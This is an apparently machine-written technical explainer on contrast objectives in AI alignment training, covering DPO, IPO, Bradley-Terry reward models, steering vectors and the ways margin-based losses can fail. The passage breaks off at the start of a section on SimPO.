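# Optimizing contrasts instead of targets in AI alignment

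## Rewarding a difference and rewarding a target

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to behave as people intend. Much of that work consists of choosing a loss, the number that training pushes down. A loss can be lowest when a model produces a particular answer or reaches a particular score. It can also depend only on the gap between a good case and a bad case, so that training widens the gap without setting how good the good case has to be. Preference training, steering vectors, probes built on paired prompts and debate before a judge all use such a gap.

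### The two objectives

A language model takes a prompt x and assigns a probability to every possible response y. It works token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), so the probability of a whole response, π(y | x), is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. Researchers usually work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25 has probability 0.1 and log-probability −2.3. The probabilities of all responses to a prompt add up to one, so when one response loses probability, others must gain it.

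A target objective is a loss that is smallest when an output or score reaches a stated value or matches a given example. The standard case is imitation. Someone supplies an answer t, and training minimizes the cross-entropy loss:

L = −log π(t | x)

The loss is 2.3 when the model gives t a probability of 0.1, and zero when that probability is 1. Supervised fine-tuning, the usual first step after a model's initial training, minimizes the average of this loss over many prompts and answers. Fitting a model to numerical grades by squared error is also a target objective.

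A contrast objective is a loss that depends only on the difference between the scores of a good case and a bad case:

L = ℓ( s(good) − s(bad) )

Here s is some score, and ℓ is a function that falls as the difference, called the margin, grows, at least around the point where training starts. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) write a family of preference losses in this form, with log-probability as the score. The family includes direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

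Suppose one model gives the good and bad responses log-probabilities of −10 and −12, and another gives them −110 and −112. Both models have the same margin of 2 between the responses and the same loss, but the second will practically never produce the good response. This is one of three ways a contrast can fail. The margin can also grow without limit, and the two responses can differ in a way nobody intended.

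A loss can use good and bad examples without being a contrast objective. One example is ASFT, discussed by Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. The alignment part of its loss is −log π(good) − log(1 − π(bad)). The first term is lowest when the good response has probability 1, the second is lowest when the bad response has probability 0, and neither term compares the two probabilities. They call such losses pointwise, and they call losses that depend on the margin between the two responses pairwise. In their comparison of preference methods, this distinction mattered more than the particular loss function or score.

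### From comparisons to scores

Human judgments often arrive as bare choices: A is better than B. To get from choices to scores, most alignment work uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = σ( s(A) − s(B) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Chess ratings work on the same principle.

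*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the model to deep reinforcement learning. People watched two short clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better one. A neural network scored each clip, and training minimized −log σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected)), a contrast objective. A second process then trained the agent to earn high scores from this network. Comparisons don't determine where zero lies, so the team shifted the scores to have a mean of zero. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states the general result for language models, that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt.

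### Why people use contrasts

One reason to train on comparisons is that people find it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores, as Christiano and colleagues found. Their contractors answered an average query in three to five seconds. They also tested both kinds of label without human raters, using an oracle that knew the true reward and supplied either comparisons or exact totals. The network fitted the exact totals by squared error. Comparisons still worked much better on simulated robotics tasks, probably because rewards there vary a lot in scale, which makes them hard to predict directly. On the Atari games, where the team had clipped rewards to little more than their sign, neither comparisons nor totals worked consistently better.

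Most studies of human raters also find pairwise choices more reliable than ratings. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of computer-generated gestures that accompany speech, inter-rater reliability was 0.77 for pairwise choices and 0.62 for rating scales, and raters finished each pairwise page about six seconds faster. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, ran a cleaner test, because the same experts judged the same 150 Chinese paintings both ways. Agreement between the experts' rankings, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.795 with preferences and 0.697 with ratings from 1 to 5. Agreement was still higher with preferences when the team equalized the number of judgments.

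But the preferences alone gave a ranking in arbitrary units, with no way to compare a landscape with a figure painting. Zhao and colleagues therefore tied the scale to paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on. Without these paintings, the average gap between the scores from two standard ways of converting preferences rose from 0.157 to 0.282 on the five-point scale.

AI judges can show the same pattern. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), two AI judges assessed six candidate replies in each of 300 situations. Their verdicts correlated at 0.71 when they compared replies directly and at 0.36 when they scored each reply separately. To reach a correlation of 0.8, separate scoring would need about seven judge calls per reply, while comparison would need 1.6. But separate scores were fairly reliable for plain quality, at 0.59 among one model's samples and 0.78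 between models, so the case for comparison depends on what the judge is assessing.

A contrast also needs no ideal answer. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show this with a deliberately trivial measure of quality, the number of bold section headings in a response. Their model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, wrote 5.9 on average. They trained it in several ways:

| Training | Headings per response |
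|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Prefer 3 headings over 2 (DPO) | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings over 3 (DPO) | 1.1 |
| Prefer 3 headings over another 3 (DPO) | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate the examples brought its number of headings down towards theirs, as expected when the examples are the target. Training it to prefer three headings over two pushed the number far beyond anything in the data, until nearly every word was a heading. This shows that a model can learn from a difference alone, but also that it can overshoot, since nothing in the loss discouraged it from writing as many as 81 headings.

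The effect also holds for more useful qualities. Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer the answers of a 3-billion-parameter model over those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Its average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 when it was trained on the original data, which relied on much stronger models. But performance fell below the starting point when both answers came from far stronger models, with a 72-billion-parameter model's answers preferred over those of a 32- or 14-billion-parameter one.

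They explain this geometrically, treating the ideal classifier as a direction and measuring each teacher by the cosine of its angle to that direction. A weak teacher might have a cosine of 0.3 and a weaker one 0.1. If both teachers are vectors of length one, subtracting the weaker from the stronger leaves a vector with a component of 0.2 along the ideal direction. That component can help even a student that already has a cosine of 0.6. Geng and colleagues prove for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, that such a student improves with high probability if there are enough dimensions and the teachers' errors don't line up too closely with the student's own.

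### What a difference cancels

Subtraction also removes whatever the two cases have in common, including shared noise. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, described the effect in 1927. Someone who looks at two handwriting samples in a generous mood will overrate both, so the two errors rise and fall together. If the errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation r, the variance of the difference is

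Var = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂

If both variances are 1 and the judgments are independent, r is 0 and the difference has variance 2. With r = 0.9, the variance is 1 + 1 − 1.8 = 0.2, a tenth as large, so one correlated pair estimates the gap as precisely as the average of ten independent pairs. For example, each error might consist of a shared part with variance 0.9 and an independent part with variance 0.1. The shared part cancels in the difference, and the variances of the two independent parts add up to 0.2.

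The benefit depends entirely on the correlation r. At r = 0.5 the difference is as noisy as a single score, and below that it is noisier. The correlation can be negative because, as Thurstone noted, an unusually fine specimen may make its neighbour look worse. At r = −0.5 the variance of the difference would be three times that of a single score.

Tests of language models give an idea of how large r is in practice, because researchers often pair two models' results by running both on the same questions and studying the difference on each one. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, considers two models that each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. Without pairing, their scores must differ by 11 percentage points to count as different at the usual significance level. Pairing lowers that to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers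 it to between 2 and 4. Over more than a hundred thousand pairs of models, Wang finds that the variance of the paired difference is typically about that of one model's score, which implies a correlation near 0.5. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, also recommends pairing to reduce variance and works through an example with a correlation of 0.5. Miller states that the variance falls by one third in this example, but the paper's formula gives a reduction of one half (from 1/6 to 1/12, not to 1/9).

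When two cases are more alike, more of their shared variation cancels in the difference between them. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) tests image classifiers on the same picture before and after a disturbance. For digital corruptions, the variance of the paired difference is about a third of what independent samples would give. The ratio is 0.87 on one real-world image set and approaches 1 under the most extreme conditions, where pairing helps very little.

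Comparing answers to the same prompt also has drawbacks. The prompt's difficulty cancels, but the answers may be nearly equal in merit, which makes the label close to a coin toss. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues on these grounds against the practice of comparing answers only within a prompt. The theory does not require it, and under fairly general assumptions, pairs from different prompts differ more in reward on average, which makes the annotations more consistent. Subtraction also cancels useful information along with noise, such as the fact that both answers are false or both are harmful.

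### What the four methods contrast

Two of the methods use the model's activations, the vectors of numbers it computes at each layer for each token. A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a statement is true, from an activation a. It computes a score w·a + b and usually converts it to a probability with the sigmoid. The difference between the scores of two activations is w·(a₁ − a₂), which does not depend on b. Differences can therefore determine the direction w, but not the threshold at which a single text counts as true.

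**Preference losses** contrast the log-probabilities of a chosen and a rejected response to the same prompt. DPO first subtracts the log-probability that a frozen copy of the model, the reference model, assigns to each response. It then rewards the margin between the two results.

**Steering vectors** are computed from contrast pairs, which are pairs of texts made to differ in one property, such as honesty, and otherwise alike. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studies a common version called contrastive activation addition. This method takes the difference between the model's activations on the two texts, averages it over many pairs, and adds the result to the model's activations as it writes.

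**Paired-prompt probes** also contrast activations, for example those from a prompt to answer honestly and those from a prompt to lie. This produces a detector that scores new text without changing the model's behaviour.

**Debate** contrasts two arguments. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a judge, who can be a person or a model, gives the verdict that sets the reward. One debater gains what the other loses, so the reward depends on which argument persuades the judge more, regardless of how good either argument is.

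Preference losses train the model on the difference between two responses' scores. Each update can change both scores, and over thousands of updates the model can drift far in any direction the loss ignores. Debate also rewards a difference when the judge's verdicts are used to train the debaters, but it can be run with fixed models just to help the judge decide.

Steering vectors and probes use a direction extracted from a model without changing its weights. The activations therefore can't shift to score better on the objective, and an average of differences stays fixed. The main risk is that the direction contains more than the intended property. Steering vectors carry a second risk because someone has to choose how strongly to apply them, and Braun notes that high strengths can degrade the text.

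## When maximizing a difference has a bad solution

A contrast objective can have a bad solution even when the optimizer works perfectly. Both scores can rise or fall together (a free level), the margin can keep growing (an unbounded margin), or the good and bad cases can differ in something nobody meant to reward (a confounded contrast). Researchers have studied each of these problems, but the division into three and the names are this report's own.

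### Free level

Adding the same number c to both scores leaves the margin, and so the loss, unchanged:

(s(good) + c) − (s(bad) + c) = s(good) − s(bad)

*Common Pitfalls of Margin-based Preference Optimization in Language Model Alignment* points out that in preference training, the margin between two responses can improve while their probabilities both rise or both fall.

The number c can also differ from prompt to prompt. This makes no difference when a reward model, a network that scores responses, picks the best of several answers to one prompt. But it matters when someone uses the scores to select the best 30% of answers from a pool covering many prompts, because one prompt's answers might all get an extra 5 points and crowd out better answers to other prompts.

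*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured this effect by training the same model in three ways on prompts with four rated responses each. One version learned both how the four responses differed and what their average rating was. Another learned only the differences, and the third learned the differences along with averages shuffled between prompts. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model and ratings from 0 to 4, the version with correct averages selected responses rated 0.118 points higher than the version without averages, and 0.111 higher than the version with shuffled ones. The version without averages was slightly better at ordering answers to the same prompt, with an accuracy of 76.1% against 75.3%, so a benchmark that only compares answers within a prompt would have favoured it even though it selected lower-rated responses.

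The level of a reward model's scores on a prompt can still be informative when the loss doesn't constrain it, though. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also took six existing reward models and adjusted each score by subtracting the model's average score on other answers to the same prompt. This keeps every ranking within a prompt but removes the differences between prompts. The selected responses became less helpful for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The largest drop came from a model trained on pairwise preferences, so its scores held useful information about which prompts had good answers, although the pairwise loss did nothing to ensure this. One likely reason is that a single network scores every prompt, so what it learns about quality on one prompt carries over to others.

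Christiano and colleagues anchored the scores by setting their average to zero, which fixes the level but adds no information about whether any of the cases are good. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses more informative anchors. Its reward model gives each response an average reward and a standard deviation. Comparisons alone can't determine the zero point or the scale of these values, so the paper adds the probabilities that each response clears two fixed quality thresholds, which determine both.

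### Unbounded margin

The usual preference loss, −log σ(m), shrinks quickly as the margin grows:

| Margin m | Loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.313 |
| 5 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.00005 |

The loss approaches zero as the margin grows but never reaches it, so no finite margin minimizes the loss.

Disagreement between raters can keep the optimal reward gap m finite. If 75% of people prefer A to B, the average loss is 0.75 × (−log σ(m)) + 0.25 × (−log σ(−m)). This is lowest at m = log 3, or about 1.1, where the predicted chance that A wins is 75%. But if everyone prefers A, the optimal gap under the Bradley-Terry model is infinite, as *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) notes. When a dataset has only one label per pair, the labels look the same as if all raters had agreed.

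The same thing happens to a linear classifier with weights w. Its data are linearly separable if some w gives every example a positive margin. Suppose two examples have margins of 1 and 2, for a total loss of 0.44. Multiplying w by ten raises the margins to 10 and 20 and cuts the loss to 0.00005, without changing any classifications.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that no finite weights minimize such a loss. From any starting point, a step in a separating direction raises every margin and so lowers every term of the loss. Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, therefore makes them grow without limit. Their length grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so doubling the length reached after a thousand steps takes about a million steps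 in total.

The direction of the weights does converge. As the margins grow, the examples with the smallest margins dominate the gradient, and the direction approaches the one that keeps the nearest examples as far as possible from the boundary. Infinite weights are therefore harmless if only the classifications matter, and Soudry and colleagues show that the classifications can keep improving even while the loss on held-out data rises. Infinite weights are a problem if someone reads the scores as probabilities, because wrong answers can then have probabilities near 1. They are also a problem if the score is the log-probability of a response, because the model's behaviour changes as the margin grows.

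A cap either gives the margin m a finite best value or removes the reward for increasing it past some point. The squared loss (m − 1)² is lowest at m = 1 and rises to 4 at m = 3, so minimizing it reduces a margin that is too large. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), is zero from m = 1 onwards, so it stops rewarding a larger margin but doesn't reduce one that is already above 1. Identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO, uses a squared loss to give the margin a finite best value.

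### Confounded contrast

Suppose a model scores answers by two features, truth and length:

score = a × truth + b × length

In every training pair, the good answer is true and long, and the bad one is false and short. If each feature differs by one unit, the margin is a + b. All weights with the same sum then have the same loss, but they behave very differently when the true answer is the shorter one and the margin is a − b:

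| Weights (a, b) | Margin in training pairs | Margin when the true answer is shorter |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | −2 |
| (5, −3) | 2 | 8 |

Collecting more pairs of the same kind doesn't help, because each one adds the same equation. The training algorithm determines which of these solutions the model reaches, and that solution may have little to do with what people wanted. When the weights start at zero, gradient descent raises each one in proportion to how much its feature differs within the pairs. If length differs by three units for every unit of truth, the length weight b ends up three times as large as the truth weight a. On a pair where the true answer is three units shorter, the margin is then a − 3b = −8a, so the model scores the false answer higher.

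Human raters' habits can introduce a confound. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers raters whose choices reflect partly their considered judgment and partly defaults, such as a preference for concise answers or familiar formats. Checking how well a single score per response fits the data can miss these defaults. Scores can reproduce a set of comparisons exactly if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop, such as A against B, B against C and C against A. A steady preference for concise answers meets this condition, so Bradley-Terry scores can fit it perfectly. The scores then misorder responses wherever the habit outweighs the considered judgment.

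### Many representations with the same loss

Contrastive representation learning offers the clearest experiments on this problem. It trains a network without labels to turn inputs such as images into vectors, called representations, which people then use for other tasks. Two altered copies of one image form a good pair and should get similar vectors, while copies of different images form bad pairs. If s⁺ is the similarity of the good pair and sᵢ⁻ that of the i-th bad pair, a standard loss is

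L = log( 1 + Σᵢ exp(−(s⁺ − sᵢ⁻)) )

This is a contrast objective, and with a single bad pair it equals −log σ(s⁺ − s⁻).

Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, tested it on strings of +1s and −1s. The label to predict depended only on the first few entries. To make altered copies, they shrank all the other entries by a random factor. They then measured how well a linear classifier could predict the label from each representation:

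| Representation | Contrastive loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Good solution, by construction | 4.939 | 100% |
| Bad solution, by construction | 4.939 | 50% |
| Neural network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Neural network with a penalty on large weights | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear function | 5.134 | 99.5% |

Two solutions had the same loss, but one gave a perfect classifier and the other gave one no better than chance. Among the trained representations, the one with the highest loss performed best. The bad solution exists because shrinking an entry doesn't change its sign, so a flexible enough function, unlike a linear one, can recover the whole original string and build its representation around the irrelevant entries.

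The outcome therefore depends on inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training algorithm to find some solutions rather than others. *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning* (HaoChen and Ma, 2022) shows that a model with limited capacity recovers groupings in the data that suit its architecture and leaves out many others. So limited capacity can help, but only if the architecture suits the groupings that people care about.

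The choice of pairs matters too. Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026), in *The Loss Is Not Enough*, generated data from points on a sphere and checked whether a network could recover the points' positions. When the two members of a good pair could differ in every coordinate, an ordinary network recovered the positions with an R² of at least 0.99, where 1 is perfect. Holding one coordinate fixed within each good pair lowered R² to between 0.05 and 0.25 for four of the five ways of generating the data. For the fifth, R² averaged 0.72 but varied widely between runs.

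In this case, good pairs always share the fixed coordinate and bad pairs usually don't, so that coordinate helps tell them apart. Zaliaduonis and colleagues prove that shrinking the other coordinates brings good pairs closer together and gives a strictly lower loss than any solution that preserves distances.

They tried two repairs. The first draws bad pairs that also share the fixed coordinate. This makes faithful solutions optimal again, but other solutions are optimal too, and R² recovered only to 0.60–0.65. The second keeps the original loss but uses a network built to reverse the process that generated the data, which raised R² to 0.88–1.00. This requires knowing that process, which people rarely do for real data. On a set of small photographs, a convolutional network, whose structure suits images, beat a plain network by a wider margin when the altered copies varied less.

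### Misordering a pair on which everyone agrees

A contrast loss can also go wrong because the model can't adjust each score separately. Social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences, has a basic requirement that A should rank above B if everyone prefers A to B. This is called unanimity or Pareto optimality. Bradley-Terry training meets this requirement when every response has a score that can be set independently. In that case, it ranks responses by how often they win against a random alternative, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

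In practice, a reward model computes scores from features of the response, so changing one score changes others. The best-fitting reward can then violate unanimity by ranking B above A even though every voter prefers A. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove that when rewards are linear in a fixed set of features, this can happen with every loss in a broad class of convex losses that includes the Bradley-Terry and hinge losses. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found an incorrect value in the proof, but the theorem still holds after the correction.

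*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows how this can happen with a single voter and weights of length 1. In a numerical version of its example, response A has features (1, 0), B has (0, 0) and C has (−0.1, 0.1). A voter with weights (0.5, 1) gives them scores of 0.5, 0 and 0.05, so the voter prefers A to C and C to B. Scaled to length 1, the voter's own weights have a total Bradley-Terry loss of 1.68 over the three comparisons. The weights with the lowest loss are about (0.998, 0.055), with a loss of 1.34. They give C a score of −0.09, which puts it below B, contrary to the voter's preference.

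Hollender and Kraiczy interpret the fixed length as a budget. A differs from the other two responses by about one unit of the first feature, so putting weight on that feature creates two large margins. B and C are so close together that even the best weights would separate them only slightly. The budget therefore goes to the first feature, and B and C end up ranked in the wrong order.

With several voters, disagreement can limit the margin as a budget does. If some prefer A to B and others prefer B to A, the loss includes both −log σ(m) and −log σ(−m), so a large margin in either direction makes one of these terms large. More flexible models don't remove the problem in general. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with bounded weights.

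We can't tell from these worst-case constructions how often such errors happen. Nasipuri and colleagues give some evidence from real preference data with labels from individual annotators. Their method for fitting linear rewards penalizes misordering pairs on which all or most annotators agree. On one dataset, ordinary Bradley-Terry training did make such errors, and their method made 16% fewer in total.

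A target objective would avoid the failure in the setting Ge and colleagues study. If each voter's true scores are linear in the features, the average across voters is linear too. Given those scores, a squared-error fit could match the average exactly, and the average respects every unanimous preference. This fit needs the sizes of the differences between scores, which comparisons discard.

Choosing the comparisons differently can also help. Hollender and Kraiczy show that, under some further assumptions, linear rewards satisfy unanimity if the differences between compared responses have equal length and point equally in all directions. Real datasets won't meet this condition exactly, but the result suggests balancing the comparisons instead of replacing the loss. Even with balanced comparisons, the reward can contradict a ranking that a majority supports on every pair.

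### Which repair fixes which failure

An anchor fixes a free level, a cap stops an unbounded margin, and balanced pairs remove a confound. Adding a level c to the earlier example shows why they aren't interchangeable. The score is now a × truth + b × length + c, and balanced pairs are a set in which the true answer is longer in half the pairs and shorter in the other half:

| Training | Best solution |
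|---|---|
| Logistic loss, true answer always longer | a + b grows forever; a − b and c are open |
| Squared loss, true answer always longer | a + b = 1; a − b and c are open |
| Logistic loss, balanced pairs | b = 0 and a grows forever; c is open |
| Squared loss, balanced pairs | a = 1 and b = 0; c is open |
| Squared loss, balanced pairs, average score set to zero | a = 1 and b = 0; c is fixed |

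Balancing works here because half the pairs have margin a + b and the other half a − b. The squared loss is smallest when both margins equal 1, which requires a = 1 and b = 0. But someone can balance length, or any other feature, only if they already know it is a problem.

Capping the margin doesn't stop the trained model from ending up arbitrarily far from the reference model, even at the lowest possible loss. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) demonstrates this for IPO with three possible responses, of which the training data cover only two. Minimizing the loss fixes the ratio between the probabilities of those two, say at 3 to 1. Probabilities of 0.75, 0.25 and 0 satisfy this, but so do 0.003, 0.001 and 0.996, which put nearly all the probability on the response missing from the training data.

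A penalty on each score, rather than on the margin, can do both jobs. Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, use one to train image generators on groups of N images for the same prompt. Each image's score sᵢ measures how much the model has improved on a frozen reference model at reconstructing that image from noise. Its weight wᵢ is positive if a reward model rates the image highly compared with the rest of the group, and the weights sum to zero. The loss and its best solution are

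L = −Σᵢ wᵢsᵢ + (λ/N) Σᵢ sᵢ², with sᵢ = N wᵢ / (2λ)

The best scores are finite, and they sum to zero. Adding c to all of them wouldn't change the first term, but it would raise the penalty by λc². The number λ sets how large the scores get. The penalty doesn't correct the weights, so if the reward model favours bright colours, the trained model will too.

Capping the size of the weights can even cause an error. In Hollender and Kraiczy's example, the voter's preferences are separable, so without the cap the loss could approach zero only if the weights ordered all three responses correctly. With the cap, putting B and C in the wrong order gives a lower loss.

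## How preference losses turn comparisons into a margin

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that a reward model scores highly. The loss in direct preference optimization (DPO) follows from the same objective, but the term that would set the level of the scores cancels in the derivation.

### From a reward to a log-ratio

RLHF looks for the policy π (the usual name for the model in training) with the highest value of

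E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the responses y that the policy writes to a prompt x. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model π_ref, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, the best policy always gives the single response with the highest reward, even if another response scores almost as high, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes. The penalty also keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

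The best policy has an exact formula. Both terms are averages over the same responses, so the objective equals

−β E[ log( π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)) ) ]

The expression under π(y | x) would be a probability distribution if its values added up to one. Their sum over all responses is the normalizer Z(x), and dividing by it gives a proper distribution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

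The objective is now β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The policy affects only the second term, which is largest when the divergence is zero, so the optimal policy is π*. It multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response, which is far too expensive. Rafailov and colleagues get around this by solving the formula for the reward:

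r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels. Replacing π* with the policy in training gives the DPO loss:

L = −log σ(βh)

h = log( π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen) ) − log( π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) )

A response's score is therefore β log(π / π_ref), which measures how much more likely the response has become since training began. The margin is βh. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so h is 0 and the loss is 0.693 on every pair.

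Each training step pushes up the log-probability of the chosen response and pushes down that of the rejected one, both with weight βσ(−βh). This weight starts at β/2 and shrinks as the margin h grows, so pairs that the model still orders wrongly get more weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

### What the cancellation removes

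In theory, cancelling Z(x) loses nothing. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The policy's probabilities must also add up to one, so the responses' log-ratios can't all rise or all fall together.

But preference data compare only a few responses to each prompt. Those few can all become less likely if responses that nobody compared become more likely. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the data contain one comparison, in which A beats B. Two policies, P and Q, then have the same loss at β = 0.1:

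| | Reference | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (chosen) | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| B (rejected) | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| C (never compared) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| h | 0 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.650 | 0.650 |
| KL from the reference | 0 | 0.057 | 1.153 |

For P, the log-ratios are log(0.64/0.5) = 0.247 for A and log(0.16/0.3) = −0.629 for B. For Q, they are −1.833 and −2.708. Both are about 2.08 lower than for P, so h is 0.875 in each case and the loss is −log σ(0.0875) = 0.650. P is a sensible response to the data, but Q gives the preferred answer only 8% of the time, down from 50% before training, and puts 90% of its probability on an answer that the data contain no information about.

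The KL penalty in the original objective distinguishes P from Q, because Q's divergence from the reference model is twenty times P's. RLHF estimates this penalty on the policy's own responses, and nine out of ten of Q's would be C. DPO's loss has no term for C. The two objectives share an optimum when the comparisons determine the reward of every response, but the loss on a few pairs doesn't include the KL penalty in the objective it was derived from. One more comparison, in which A beats C, would separate the policies, with a loss of 0.681 for P and 0.874 for Q.

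The earlier IPO example with three responses has the same gap in its data. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves that IPO's solution is unique if the compared responses include everything the reference model can produce. A language model can produce practically any text, so no dataset comes close to meeting this condition.

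The example shows only that the loss doesn't rule out a policy like Q, which might be hard to reach by gradient descent from the reference model. In practice, the probability of chosen responses often falls during training, though usually less drastically than in the example.

### Why the KL penalty can stop working

DPO also has an unbounded margin, and Azar and colleagues explain how this undermines the KL penalty even when the data cover every response. They show that when the Bradley-Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO both maximize the average log-odds of winning, log(p / (1 − p)), minus the KL penalty, where p is the chance that a response beats an alternative. Log-odds have no upper limit. Raising p from 50% to 73% adds about 1 to them, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.6%.

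If every rater prefers A to B, the log-odds are infinite and outweigh any finite penalty. The optimal policy then gives B a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. Real preferences are rarely unanimous, but small samples can make them look that way. When 80% of people prefer A, three raters will all choose A about half the time.

Ordinary RLHF is partly protected from this because its reward model doesn't fit the data perfectly. A perfect fit would require infinite rewards, but regularization keeps the learned ones finite, so the KL penalty still has some effect. Azar and colleagues argue that DPO loses this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

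### IPO's finite margin

IPO replaces the log-odds with p itself. Its reward for a response is the chance of beating an alternative drawn from a fixed distribution, such as the reference model, and a probability can't exceed 1. The difference is clearest with a strong penalty. Suppose A and B are the only responses, the reference model gives each a probability of 50%, and β is 10. The optimal probability of A is then:

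| Share of raters who prefer A | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 53.5% | 50.7% |
| 99% | 61.3% | 51.2% |
| 99.99% | 71.5% | 51.2% |
| 100% | 100% | 51.2% |

Raising agreement from 99.99% to 100% moves the policy from 71.5% to 100% under DPO but barely changes it under IPO. The two rewards have different scales, so the same β doesn't mean the same strictness in both columns, but no value of β would keep DPO below 100% in the last row.

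To train on individual comparisons, IPO counts each pair twice. In one direction the chosen response wins, and the loss pulls h towards 1/β. In the other the rejected response doesn't win, and the loss pulls h towards 0. The average of (h − 1/β)² and h² is lowest halfway between, so up to a constant and a scale factor the loss is

L = ( h − 1/(2β) )²

At β = 0.1 the best h is 5, which makes the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one about 148 times their value under the reference model. At β = 1 the best h is 0.5, and the odds rise by a factor of 1.6. A stronger penalty now always means a smaller change in these odds.

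Azar and colleagues tested this on a toy example with three responses and no prompt, in which each pair appeared once and the comparisons formed a consistent ranking. Over ten runs at each setting, DPO put all its probability on the top response however strong the penalty, while IPO stayed close to the reference model when the penalty was strong. The experiment confirms the mathematics in a case small enough to solve exactly, but it can't show how much the problem matters for a language model, whose training usually stops long before the loss reaches its minimum.

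A finite margin still does not constrain the level. P and Q have the same h, so both have an IPO loss of (0.875 − 5)² = 17.0. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that models trained with DPO and IPO on a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness both did significantly worse on unrelated tests of common sense and mathematics. This suggests that neither loss preserves what a model already does well. A model trained with an explicit penalty for departing from the reference model kept its performance.

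Reaching the best IPO margin also does not guarantee that the chosen response ends up more likely than the rejected one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that the target applies to the change in their odds from the reference model. If the reference model makes the rejected response 3,000 times as likely as the chosen one, raising the odds of the chosen response by a factor of 148 still leaves the rejected response about 20 times as likely. Such a large initial gap can easily occur when the rejected response is much shorter, because every extra token lowers a response's probability.

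### SimPO and SLiC

*SimPO* (2024), short for simple preference optimization, removes the reference model. Its score is β times the average log-probability per token, so a long response no longer scores lower merely for having more tokens. The loss also subtracts a constant γ from the margin m:

L = −log σ( m − γ )

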